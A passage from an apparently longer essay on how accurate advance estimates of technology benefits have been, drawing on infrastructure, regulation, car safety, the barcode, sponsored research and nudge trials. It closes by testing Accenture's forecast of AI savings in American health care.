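These features avoid most of the problems that held back exoskeletons and telecare. The user already owns the device and can switch a feature on and adjust it without an assessor's permission. Developers can spread their costs over all the device's buyers. If a feature costs $50 million to develop and a billion phones carry it, the cost is five cents a phone. Little money is therefore wasted if only one owner in a hundred uses it, unlike when a $90,000 device goes unused.

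The benefit of assistive technology is still hard to put a number on. Surveys count users, but they don't show how much a screen reader adds to someone's earnings or independence. That gain also depends on how other people build their web pages. In 2025, WebAIM ran an automated check of a million home pages and found accessibility errors, such as images without descriptions, on about 95% of them. Speech recognition has tended to make more mistakes with people whose disability affects their speech, who may need it most.

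Some people did foresee the general direction. When the US Congress passed the decoder law in 1990, it predicted that built-in decoders would enlarge the audience for captions and so encourage broadcasters to caption more programmes. Congress later required captions on most new programmes, so the larger audience was evidently not enough. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) predicted that by 2009 blind people would carry pocket-sized reading machines, deaf people would read live transcriptions of speech, and paralysed people would walk and climb stairs in computer-controlled machines. The first two became everyday phone features, though live transcription took about ten years longer than Kurzweil expected. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the benefits of either feature comparable to the $2 trillion that McKinsey gave for robotic limbs and exoskeletons.

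## How large the errors are across many estimates, and when estimates were too low

The cases so far may make advance estimates look worse than they usually are. McKinsey's figure for exoskeletons is easy to remember because it was so far off, and researchers have more reason to check claims that already look doubtful. Successes that nobody put a number on beforehand, such as screen readers on phones, can't count as forecasts that came true. Collections of many estimates reduce this problem but don't remove it, because someone still chooses which cases to include.

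### Data analytics and IT projects

In 2011 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated what companies and governments in five fields could gain from analysing large amounts of data. Its follow-up report, *The age of analytics* (2016), estimated how much of that potential benefit each field had captured: 50 to 60% for location-based services, 30 to 40% for American retail, 20 to 30% for manufacturing, and 10 to 20% for both American health care and the European public sector. The midpoints of these ranges average 29%.

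This is close to automation, since much of the potential came from software making or guiding decisions that people used to make. The ranking also fits the earlier cases. A driver with a smartphone can use live traffic data at once, but a hospital has to change how it works first. McKinsey had estimated the potential in health care at about $300 billion a year, so 10 to 20% of that would be $30 billion to $60 billion.

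But there are only five cases, and McKinsey was assessing its own estimates, relying largely on interviews with experts. It wrote that it was still convinced "this potential has not been oversold". Since McKinsey had estimated only potential, the percentages are more useful as a measure of how slowly organisations capture such benefits than of how wrong the estimates were.

*Delivering Large-Scale IT Projects on Time, on Budget, and on Value* (Bloch, Blumberg and Laartz, 2012) covers a much larger set of more than 5,400 IT projects, which McKinsey studied with the University of Oxford. On average, projects with budgets above $15 million cost 45% more than planned and delivered 56% less value than predicted, so the average share realised was 44%. These projects may be the best match for office automation, but the article doesn't report the spread around the average and gives little detail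 on how the companies measured value.

### Roads, railways and dams

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected data on 2,062 public projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. They included every bridge, building, bus rapid transit line, dam, power plant, railway, road and tunnel for which they could find reliable figures. They divided the actual benefit, usually in the first year of operation, by the benefit forecast when the government decided to build.

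On average, projects delivered 94% of the benefit forecast. Forecasts for bridges, buildings, power plants and roads were fairly accurate on average. Railways delivered 66% of the expected benefit, usually measured in passengers, and bus rapid transit delivered 42%. No type of project exceeded its forecasts on average, and the forecasts did not become more accurate over time.

Rail projects cost 40% more than planned on average, a larger error than the one in benefits and in the opposite direction. Suppose a government approves a railway because its forecast benefits are twice its forecast cost. If both errors are average, the actual benefits are 0.94 times the actual cost (2 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40), so the railway costs society more than it returns.

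None of these projects is much like automation, but railways and bus lines, like telemedicine, depend on people giving up another way of doing something. That may be why forecasts for railways and bus lines were worse than those for roads, which serve people who already drive. First-year counts understate the use of services that grow slowly, and passenger counts include people who would otherwise have made the same trip by bus. Flyvbjerg and Bester also warn that they had few benefit figures for most types of project.

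### Military aircraft and missiles

*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), a RAND study of 22 American military aircraft and missiles, compared the earliest available estimate of each system's production cost with the latest. Adjusted for inflation and for smaller orders than planned, the latest estimate was on average 2.4 or 3.2 times the first, depending on which of two analysts made the adjustments. The ratios for individual systems ranged from 0.6 to 14.7.

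First cost estimates were further off for systems that needed larger technical advances. The final cost was 1.3 to 1.4 times the first estimate for systems that needed only a small advance, and 3.4 to 5 times for those that needed a large one. The ten systems with data on timing took 1.5 times as long as expected to enter service, an average delay of two years.

Performance came much closer to the forecasts. Most systems missed a target for range, accuracy or reliability, but usually by a small margin, because the military punished contractors more for poor performance than for delays or higher costs.

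The delays matter for automation because an estimate for a particular year can be wrong on timing alone. If a machine should be ready in four years and takes six, its benefit in the fifth year is zero. The good results on performance are less reassuring, since a machine can meet its specification and still do little good. Marshall and Meckling called a weapon's usefulness its "utility" and did not try to measure it, because it depends on what the enemy builds and which wars break out. They noted that hydrogen warheads made ballistic missiles far more useful and changed the value of the winged missiles the United States was then developing, much as seat belts changed the value of the airbag.

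### American regulations

US agencies have to estimate the benefits and costs of a major rule before they issue it. Three collections compare these estimates with later results, and all three treat an estimate as accurate if it was within about 25%.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, asked more than 50 experts for examples and ended up with 25 environmental and workplace rules, including a few from other countries. They focused on costs, but also checked whether each rule had reduced pollution, or whatever else it targeted, by as much as expected. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, covered 47 rules issued between 1975 and 1996 in its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005). Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*,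 draws on nine newer case studies that make 34 comparisons, 22 of them about benefits or effectiveness.

| Estimates of benefits | Too high | Accurate | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| OMB | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| OMB, without pesticide rules | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Morgenstern | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Morgenstern, without appliance standards | 10 | 6 | 1 |

Pesticide rules inflate the share of accurate estimates in OMB's record. When an agency bans a pesticide on a crop, use falls to zero, so the forecast reduction is accurate by definition unless the agency relaxes the ban. Twelve of OMB's 18 accurate estimates are for such bans. Of the 26 estimates for rules that don't involve pesticides, 18 were too high.

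Morgenstern sees only a "slight tendency" to overestimate and says that the cases are too few and too varied for statistical conclusions. But five of the six low estimates come from a single study of efficiency standards for fridges, washing machines and other appliances. That study attributes to the standards every improvement that the official models did not predict. Some of those improvements would probably have happened without the standards and belong in the baseline. Without the appliance estimates, ten estimates were too high and one was too low.

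The high estimates also overlap, since eight of the ten come from two studies of toxic pollution that both cover paper mills. With these overlaps, the 22 comparisons provide much less independent evidence than 22 separate cases would. The collections also share cases. OMB's 47 rules include 15 of the 28 in a later version of the study by Harrington and colleagues.

Counting estimates as high or low also hides how large the errors were, but OMB gives the size for some rules. Benefits were a tenth of the forecast for a rule on preventing chemical accidents, and at most a tenth for one on formaldehyde in foundries. Later research found no benefit from rules on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation.

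### Eight car-safety rules

The eight car-safety rules that OMB reviewed are the closest to automation, because each concerns equipment that works with little effort from the driver. OMB considered NHTSA, which made the rules, the most accurate agency it looked at.

| Rule | Year issued | Actual benefit as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third brake light, mounted high on the car | 1983 | 0.13 |
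| Passenger airbag | 1984 | 0.24 |
| Driver airbag | 1984 | 0.40 |
| Head restraints in light trucks | 1989 | 0.48 |
| Weaker bumpers | 1982 | about 0.5 |
| Lap-and-shoulder belts in rear seats | 1989 | 1.1 |
| Side-impact protection in light trucks | 1991 | 2 |
| Reflective tape on heavy trucks | 1992 | 2 to 3 |

The bumper rule relaxed an earlier standard, so its benefit was cheaper cars. The estimate for the third brake light was the furthest off. In tests on taxis and company cars before it was required, the light reduced rear-end crashes by about a third, but NHTSA eventually measured a reduction of 4.3%, after the effect had faded in the first few years. Other drivers probably paid more attention to the light when it was unusual, and a trial on a few thousand cars could not show what would happen once every car had one. The light is still very good value because it costs so little.

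The median rule in this table produced about half of its forecast benefit (0.49). The average is much higher, at 0.92 if the tape counts as 2.5, because two large successes make up for most of the shortfalls. Results for public works are also skewed, so their average of 0.94 doesn't mean that most of those forecasts were close to right.

A government that issues many rules gets the successes along with the failures, so the average may be the better guide for it. A buyer choosing one device should care more about the median and the spread. Here the ratio of result to forecast was about 20 times as high in the best case as in the worst.

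### Whether regulators forecast better than promoters

Regulators have a reputation for making smaller errors than the promoters of public projects, and Harrington and colleagues give a plausible explanation. An agency and its contractor both want their project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to question the figures. A company facing a new regulation does have a reason, and it often knows the industry better than the regulator. Their argument is about costs, but a company can also challenge an inflated benefit. They also cite a study of eight American cities in which local officials "grossly" overestimated how many people would use new railways.

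The second reason is that the regulator has one fewer quantity to predict, which has nothing to do with skill. A law can set how widely a device is adopted, as it did for airbags, whereas a railway planner has to predict how many people will choose the train.

These collections don't show that regulators forecast better than promoters. If anything, the benefit figures were closer to the forecasts for public works than for car safety, and the differences between roads and railways are larger than any clear difference between regulators and promoters. The collections also use different units, and tonnes of pollution, train passengers and lives saved are not equally hard to predict.

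The choice of cases has changed the conclusion before. OMB found that agencies overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they underestimated it, whereas Harrington and colleagues had found the two errors about equally common. Part of the difference came from nine estimates that OMB left out because no US federal agency had made them. In seven of those nine, the actual ratio was higher than estimated. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), a review published by Resources for the Future, called another report on regulation "deeply problematic" and OMB's comparison only "slightly less so".

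A fairer test would compare forecasts for the same device. For example, General Motors' engineers and their regulator both forecast the benefit of airbags, and the engineers came closer to the measured benefit.

### The supermarket barcode

The barcode is probably the best-known automation technology whose benefits far exceeded early forecasts. A checkout scanner reads a product number from a pattern of lines, and a computer looks up the price. The barcode's inventors filed for a patent in 1949, long before shops used it, but according to the Richmond Fed, no machine could then read the pattern reliably. The barcode also had little economic value until shops and manufacturers agreed on a common code.

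A committee of the American grocery industry chose that code in 1973, and a Marsh supermarket in Ohio scanned the first item in 1974. Studies for the committee had projected savings of a little over $40 million by the mid-1970s. In the formula, N was the number of items passing through checkouts and g was the labour saved on each. Shops justified buying the scanning equipment entirely by such "hard" savings, mainly from faster checkouts and from no longer putting a price sticker on every tin.

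The forecast was too high at first. Shops did not want to buy scanners until most products carried barcodes, and manufacturers saw little point in printing barcodes until more shops had scanners. In 1976 Business Week ran an article called "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed", which was a reasonable judgment at the time.

Adoption picked up in the 1980s as equipment became cheaper and more products carried the code. By 1984 an independent shop with five checkouts could install a system for about $75,000. Retailers had also come to expect more from "soft" benefits, such as knowing which products sold and when to reorder them, than from savings at the checkout, although the soft benefits were much harder to measure.

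In 1999, for the 25th anniversary of the first barcode scan, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers calculated how much the barcode was saving. Supermarket News reports savings of $18 billion a year for American groceries alone, while Progressive Grocer reports more than $17 billion for American retail. The study's title, *17 Billion Reasons to Say Thanks*, supports the lower figure and suggests that the study was partly meant to celebrate the barcode.

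The $40 million forecast for 1975 equals about $125 million in 1999 dollars, and the 1999 figure is some 140 times that. The ratio is not a fair measure of the error, because shops were only beginning to install scanners in the period the forecast covered, while nearly every large supermarket had them by 1999. A fair comparison would need a 1970s forecast for an industry that had fully adopted the barcode.

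The $17 billion may also be too high. American grocery shops sold about $400 billion of goods in 1999, so the saving would be about 4% of sales, several times the industry's usual profit. *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (Basker 2012) found that labour productivity rose by about 4.5% in the first few years at shops that installed scanners in the 1970s and early 1980s. Labour costs a grocery shop roughly 10% of its sales, so that gain is worth less than 0.5% of sales, or under $2 billion across the industry.

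The other $15 billion would have to come from later improvements at the checkout, lower stocks, better ordering and savings by suppliers, and some of it surely did. Ed Crenshaw, the head of Publix Super Markets, told Supermarket News that the barcode "touches virtually every area of our business", although he was also on the board of the organisation that manages the code. Many of these savings also needed cheap computers and electronic ordering, which would have saved some money even without the barcode, so crediting the barcode with the whole amount overstates its benefit.

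Economists had little large-scale evidence on the question until Basker and Simcoe traced the spread of the barcode through the records of companies that registered for it. Their 2017 research suggests that the barcode and related technologies encouraged manufacturers to offer a wider range of products and helped retailers build international supply chains. A forecast based on seconds saved at the checkout could not have included either effect. It is unclear whether shoppers gained much from the extra variety, and any gain is hard to value in money.

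The 1970s forecast was therefore too high for the date it covered, but almost certainly below the barcode's eventual value. The size of the second error is uncertain because the only figure for that total value comes from an anniversary study.

### Reflective tape, and two stories to leave out

Reflective tape on heavy trucks is a more modest case with much better data. Since 1993, the United States has required the tape on new trailers so that other drivers can see them at night. NHTSA found in a 2001 evaluation of nearly 11,000 crashes in Florida and Pennsylvania that, in the dark, trailers with tape were hit from the side or rear 29% less often than trailers without it, and 41% less often on unlit roads. OMB puts the benefit at two to three times the forecast and the cost at about what was expected.

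Tape is hardly automation, but it shares several features that helped screen readers and captions. It is cheap, nobody has to learn to use it, and organisations don't have to change how they work. Unlike the third brake light, it also doesn't seem to depend on novelty, since a driver who has seen many taped trailers still needs to see the next one in the dark.

The more famous examples of low forecasts are poor evidence. Nobody has found a record of Thomas Watson of IBM saying in 1943 that the world needed about five computers, though he is often quoted as saying so. McKinsey reportedly told AT&T in the early 1980s that there would be about 900,000 mobile phones by 2000, when the United States alone had more than 100 million users. McKinsey never published that report, so outsiders can't check what price or network coverage it assumed. Both stories are also about sales, so they don't show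 that anyone underestimated the benefits.

### Cases missing from the collections

Nobody can observe the benefits of a project that was never built, and this can make forecasts look too high even when they are right on average. Suppose a government considers 100 projects, each of which would produce benefits of $100 million. Its analysts forecast $130 million for half of them and $70 million for the other half. If the government builds only the first half, every finished project delivers 77% of its forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that this kind of selection may affect their data. Selection could easily explain an average ratio of actual to forecast benefits of 0.94, but the 34% shortfall for railways would require much larger forecasting errors.

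Missing data can also hide failures. Flyvbjerg and Bester think their figures are probably too favourable, because well-managed projects keep better records and the owners of bad ones often don't release theirs. The two kinds of selection bias the average in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

Most estimates of benefits are never checked afterward. OMB's collection covers 47 rules, fewer than one in ten of the major rules issued in the same period, and no one had checked the benefits of eight of them. Experts' memories are a poor substitute for these checks. Harrington and colleagues asked experts for rules whose costs had turned out higher or lower than expected. Some experts were sure that detailed evidence existed for particular cases, but the researchers could not find it for several of those cases.

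Academic interest further skews the selection of rules. Eight of the 25 rules in that study used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules were then a tiny fraction of all regulation. Economists like to see how these schemes turn out, and permit prices make the results easier to study. Morgenstern and colleagues at Resources for the Future later tried to avoid this bias by covering whole classes of regulation, but they could not get the data and chose among research proposals instead.

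Even a complete set of forecasts would leave out benefits that nobody had listed. If an estimate covers only labour at the checkout, a researcher who checks it will probably measure only that, and may call the forecast accurate while missing a larger gain elsewhere. Researchers can miss unlisted harms in the same way, as they nearly did with the deaths of children from airbags. Morgenstern recommends choosing rules for review at random from all major regulations, which would deal with the bias towards studying interesting cases. To catch unexpected benefits and harms, reviewers would also need to measure broad outcomes, such as deaths from all causes or a company's total costs, as well as those in the forecast.

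## Who makes the estimates and why they lean high

Most advance estimates come from people who gain something if others believe them. That is a good reason to be suspicious of them, but estimates can also turn out too high when the forecasters are honest, and even when their forecasts are unbiased on average.

### Gains, risks and self-checks

| Producer | What a high estimate can bring | What a wrong one can cost | Checks on its own estimates |
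|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Support for a new rule | Challenges from industry | Rare, but routine at NHTSA |
| Ministries | Support for a programme they have announced | Criticism from auditors, often years later | England's health department, for its IT programme |
| Consultancies | Clients and publicity | Little, since the date is often ten years away | McKinsey, for data analytics |
| Vendors and trade bodies | Sales and insurance cover | Lost customers, lawsuits | Waymo publishes its crash rates |
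| Think tanks | Influence on policy, further funding | Reputation | RAND, for electronic health records |
| Academics | Publications and grants | Reputation | Rare; they more often check other people's |
| AI companies | Customers and investment | Lost customers, lawsuits | Impossible for claims without a date or number, such as Altman's about tutors |

When RAND and McKinsey checked their own estimates, both concluded that the originals were sound and that users had been slow to realize the benefits. NHTSA, by contrast, has published results far below its own forecasts. AI companies sell the product, publish research about it and hold the usage records that outsiders would need to check their claims.

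Unlike the others who make estimates, regulators have a legal duty to publish theirs. US cabinet agencies must estimate the benefits of any rule with an economic effect of $100 million or more. They also have "heavy incentives" to sell their rules to the public, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation. The article puts the number of major rules at about 80 a year, of which scholars later examine perhaps two or three.

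One of its examples shows how a high estimate can arise without an obvious lie. The US workplace-safety agency predicted that a rule on electrical work would prevent 97 deaths a year, or 41% of a baseline of 235. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the baseline arrived at only 135 deaths, and a 41% cut from that would prevent about 55. The agency had often doubled the public counts to allow for unreported deaths. Some under-reporting is real, so the adjustment may have been sincere.

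### When the seller pays for the study

Forecasters usually take the gain per use from earlier studies, so any bias in those studies carries over into the forecast. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) measured one such bias for school programmes, using a US government archive of good-quality research. When a programme's developer had run or paid for the study, the average gain was 1.7 times as large as in independent studies of the same programme.

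The comparison depends on fairly few programmes. An earlier draft covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, but only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Wolf often had to contact researchers to find out who had paid them.

Nobody is sure what causes the difference. Wolf's team found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results, and Wolf told the Hechinger Report that a company may "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". Developers also tend to write their own tests, which match what their programme teaches. In one reading study, the researchers dropped struggling pupils who hadn't finished the programme but kept struggling pupils in the comparison group.

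More evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

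These ratios count favourable studies and don't measure how much a sponsored study exaggerates. The reviewers also rated the evidence only moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference, because sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment.

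*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that a psychiatric drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. It compared trials of the same drugs against the same alternatives, so that the result would not simply reflect companies paying for trials of better drugs. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker alone had funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Most of the overall difference disappeared once Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

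None of these studies covers forecasts, but RAND's data on electronic health records offer limited evidence. There were only eleven figures for savings on typing, but those from vendors averaged about 1.7 times the others. A forecaster has more freedom than someone running a trial, because the forecaster also chooses the scope, reach and baseline.

### Optimism bias

Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect better results than comparable cases have produced. Flyvbjerg and Bester describe talking to the chief executive of a large infrastructure company whose high-speed railway had cost more than forecast. The chief executive blamed slow construction, unexpected ground conditions and rising prices. Flyvbjerg and Bester replied that such problems are common on railways, and that the company had assumed without good reason that this one would avoid them. Hospitals do much the same when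 they blame disappointing software on untrained staff and systems that don't connect, since both problems are common in hospitals.

People who develop a product are especially likely to be optimistic. Wolf thinks there is some fraud in education research but doesn't see it everywhere, and says that developers "are proud of their products. They believe in them."

People with little to gain can make the same error. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) asked researchers and others to predict how well "nudges" had worked in trials by two teams that advise US federal and local government. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation communicates, such as a simpler letter, to encourage people to do something like get vaccinated. The median forecast was that a nudge would raise the share of people who acted by 4 percentage points, but the actual average was 1.4. People who worked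 on nudges professionally predicted 1.95.

The high estimates seem to reflect poor information more than wishful thinking. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that most forecasters relied on published studies, which report much larger effects, while the professionals presumably also knew about the failures.

### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately overstating benefits or understating costs to win approval, funding or sales. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl made the best-known argument that this happens in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), a study of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They concluded that lying best explained the low cost estimates. One reason they gave was that the estimates had not improved over the decades, as they should have if people had been making honest mistakes and learning from them.

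Forecasters can only learn from errors they hear about, which weakens that argument. Few people go back to check a forecast, and by the time the result is known the forecaster may have moved to another job.

Court cases are more direct evidence, and Flyvbjerg and Bester list several. Executives in South Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud for misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors. In 2015 courts decided the first cases about traffic forecasts, including one for Sydney's Lane Cove tunnel, which went bankrupt after attracting less than half the expected traffic. Of these cases, only the guilty pleas show that somebody lied, because investors can also sue over an honest forecast that lost them money.

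Some planning systems reward a flattering early estimate. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed every project in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022. Costs rose by an average of 28% for projects that went from early to late planning between two plans, but by only about 7% between the decision to build and completion. Because the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, a town that wants a railway has good reason to make it look cheap and useful at the start, when nobody can check, and loses little when better figures are available later. A hospital manager who wants a new computer system has a similar incentive if the hospital signs a long contract before anyone has tested the savings.

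### Choosing the highest estimate

Estimates can also be too high even when nobody is optimistic or lying. Suppose a hospital has an analyst estimate the benefits of ten projects, each of which would really be worth 100. The analyst's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 30, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The average of the ten estimates will be close to 100. But the hospital picks the project with the highest estimate, which is usually one the analyst has overestimated.

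Smith and Winkler calculated the size of this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With ten equal projects, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 1.54 standard deviations. In this example that is 46, so the hospital expects 146 and gets 100, or 68% of the estimate, even though nobody was biased.

| Number of projects considered | Average of the highest estimate | True value |
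|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 117 | 100 |
| 3 | 126 | 100 |
| 5 | 135 | 100 |
| 10 | 146 | 100 |

The projects don't have to be equal for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

1. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is truly best.
2. The chosen project's true value is no higher than the true value of the best one.
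3. The chosen project's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best project's estimate exceeds its own.
4. Because the estimates are unbiased, the error for the best project averages zero, so the error for the chosen project averages zero or more.

The overestimate is largest when the projects are equally valuable. If all three are worth 100, the hospital overestimates its choice by an average of about 26. If they are worth 70, 100 and 130, it picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by an average of 16. The original paper gave this last figure as 7, an error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

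The effect also shrinks when the estimates share errors. If the analyst used the same forecast of staff uptake for all ten projects, a mistake in it would raise or lower all ten estimates together. The hospital could still be badly disappointed, but not because it chose the highest estimate.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tried this with more realistic data. They took the benefits and costs of 461 proposed road and rail projects in Sweden as the true values, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects that then had the highest ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the estimated benefits of the selected projects were about 15% too high. With a standard deviation of 50%, they were about 30% too high, so 77% of the estimated benefits would be realised.

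That would explain much of the shortfall for railways, which delivered 66% of their forecast benefits, but only if forecasting errors are that large and governments choose projects by their estimated benefits. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite studies that disagree on whether governments do this. They also found that choosing by estimated benefits and costs was much better than choosing at random, even when the errors are large. The hospital should still choose the option with the highest estimate, but it should expect less than 146.

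People have many chances to select the most favorable figures on automation. A company may run pilots at ten sites and advertise the best, and a journalist may read five forecasts and quote the largest. RAND's decision to base its savings estimate on successful hospitals had the same effect.

### From pilot to wide use

Results often shrink when a technology is used beyond its first trials. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website about social programmes, notes that larger and more rigorous studies usually fail to confirm promising early findings. It is hard to tell how much of the shrinkage is a real loss of effect, because people mostly remember the good early findings.

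DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of the trials run by two government teams, covering more than 23 million people, with 26 trials published in academic journals. They could do this because the teams had kept records of every trial, including the failures. The published nudges raised the share of people who acted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials.

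Government nudges achieved about a sixth of the benefit reported in published academic trials, but DellaVigna and Linos, in the version of their paper published in 2022, attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication. By that estimate, the true effect of the academic nudges was about 3.6 percentage points. The published trials were much smaller than the government ones, with a median of 484 people per group compared with about 10,000, and small trials produce more flukes. DellaVigna and Linos also estimated that researchers write up and publish only about one in ten trials without a significant result, so lucky results are overrepresented in journals.

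Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. Academics more often spoke to people in person or redesigned the choices they faced, while governments mostly sent letters and emails. An agency with a million clients can't talk to each of them, so this part of the gap is a real loss of effect. For the same reason, an AI tutor may do less for pupils when no teacher is in the room.

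Some effects also wear off or depend on the trial itself, which selective publication can't explain. The third brake light prevented fewer crashes once drivers got used to it, and English telehealth patients may have looked better partly because enrolment led to extra hospital admissions in the comparison group.

### Honest error or deception

The dispute over motives is mostly about public works. Flyvbjerg argues that if bad forecasts were honest mistakes, about as many would be too high as too low. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that this doesn't follow, because choosing projects by their forecasts is enough to skew the errors in one direction. But they don't claim that planners are honest, and they write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

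According to an article in Access Magazine (2016), planners first convince themselves that a project is right and then subconsciously produce the figures to support it, which is more insidious than lying. If this is right, many forecasters couldn't tell whether they had been honest.

Flyvbjerg now leaves more room for other causes. He and Bester attribute the errors to optimism or misrepresentation, without saying how much is due to each, and accept that selection may also affect the data. Eliasson (2024) considers it uncontroversial that psychological and political biases exist, but says it is unclear how much of the overruns they cause.

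Records of finished projects can't show whether estimates lean high because of optimism, lying or selection, since all three can leave the same pattern. Researchers would also need estimates for rejected projects, or forecasts of the same project by people with and without a stake in it. Eliasson's Swedish data come closer than most to what is needed because they follow projects from an early stage. The estimates in those data are fairly accurate at the decision to build, which could mean either that planners had been deceptive until the project was safe or that honest planners had learned more about the ground and the design.

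For automation, the studies of sponsored research are probably a better guide than the argument about railways. They suggest that much of the upward bias comes from leaving out bad results. A company that withholds the results of a failed trial hasn't invented data, but it knows what it is hiding, so "honest" and "deliberate" are both poor descriptions.

The reason estimates lean high matters most when choosing a remedy. Registering trials in advance makes failures harder to hide, and better data help honest forecasters. Neither would protect a hospital that picks the option with the highest of ten unbiased estimates, because the highest is likely to be an overestimate.

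### How the conditions disappear

Estimates usually start with conditions, and people who repeat the estimates tend to drop those conditions one at a time. A news item about RAND's figure for electronic health records left out the condition that hospitals use the systems well, and Obama's campaign left out the 15-year time frame.

When people repeat an estimate without its conditions, it becomes too high even if the number stays the same. Suppose automation would save $80 billion if two unrelated conditions were both met, and nothing otherwise. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, the expected saving is $20 billion, but someone who hears only the number will expect four times as much.

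The conditions attached to an estimate can get lost without anyone lying. The researcher includes them in the report, but the press officer has only one paragraph and the politician only one sentence. Access Magazine describes the result for public works, where politicians, interest groups and the media accept forecasts "as if they were hard facts".

The Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies were 17% less likely than other studies to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results, although this estimate came from only six papers. The order of publication can also matter. England's health department announced its telehealth results six months before the paper explaining their limits was published, so when the minister promised savings of £1.2 billion, most of his audience had only the headline figures.

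### Who has reason to understate benefits

People who expect little from a technology rarely publish an estimate of its benefits, so low estimates are scarcer than high ones. But some forecasters have reason to be cautious, especially if they will be blamed for a shortfall. Eliasson cites a study of Italian public works in which the authorities tended to overestimate costs, possibly because they feared overruns. Similarly, a hospital department might understate the savings from new software if it expects its budget to shrink by the amount it promises to save. Companies that give investors a sales forecast also have reason to choose one they can beat.

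Competitors gain from making each other's products look worse. The 12 trials in which Effexor did better, for example, also made Prozac look worse. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect when comparing trials funded by different drug companies than when comparing company trials with academic or government ones. This makes sense if a company's trials favor its own drug and disadvantage its rival's.

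Companies facing a costly regulation have reason to play down its benefits. General Motors would have had to install the airbags NHTSA wanted, yet even its engineers' estimate of the benefit turned out to be too high.

Critics of a policy can drop qualifications just as its supporters do. Morgenstern saw only a slight tendency to overestimate the benefits of environmental rules, but the Cato Institute's article cites the same review as showing that regulators "generally bungle their estimates".

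## Claims about AI that can already be checked

A forecaster's motives matter less once the forecast can be compared with results. The dates of some AI forecasts have passed, and researchers have measured AI's effects in ways that let us check other claims. AI has done well in breast screening, but programmers and office staff have generally saved less time with it than they thought.

### Accenture's forecast for health care

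Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence* estimated that ten uses of AI could save American health care about $150 billion a year by 2026. ICT&health's *Accenture* (2017) reported that AI "will lead" to these savings, although Accenture had written "can potentially". Accenture says it took the likelihood of adoption into account, so its total, like McKinsey's figure for surgical robots, mixes potential benefit with a forecast.

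| Use of AI | Saving a year | Gain Accenture assumed | Closest measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in orthopaedic surgery | $40 billion | Hospital stays 21% shorter | No significant difference in most trials of abdominal and pelvic surgery |
| Virtual nursing assistants | $20 billion | 20% of nurses' time | Home monitoring in England cost more than it saved |
| Help with administrative work | $18 billion | 17% of doctors' time, 51% of nurses' | About 6% of a doctor's day |
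| Automated image diagnosis | $3 billion | None given | 44% less reading work in a Swedish trial |
| Six others, including fraud detection and fewer dosage errors | $67 billion | None given | None to compare |

Accenture's largest item, $40 billion a year in savings from robotic surgery, is very hard to believe. If a patient would have spent three days in hospital at $3,000 a day, a 21% shorter stay saves about $1,900. Surgeons would have to do 21 million robotic operations a year to save $40 billion this way, but Americans have roughly two million hip and knee replacements a year, the main use of orthopaedic robots. Accenture may have counted other savings, such as fewer repeat operations, but even if robots took part in every replacement, those savings would have to be nearly ten times as large as the savings from shorter stays. Hospitals also now send many of these patients home within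 a day without using a robot, so robots can shorten stays by less.

Accenture took its figure of a 20% saving in nurses' time from the website of Sense.ly, which sold a virtual nurse, and also used Sense.ly as its example of the technology.

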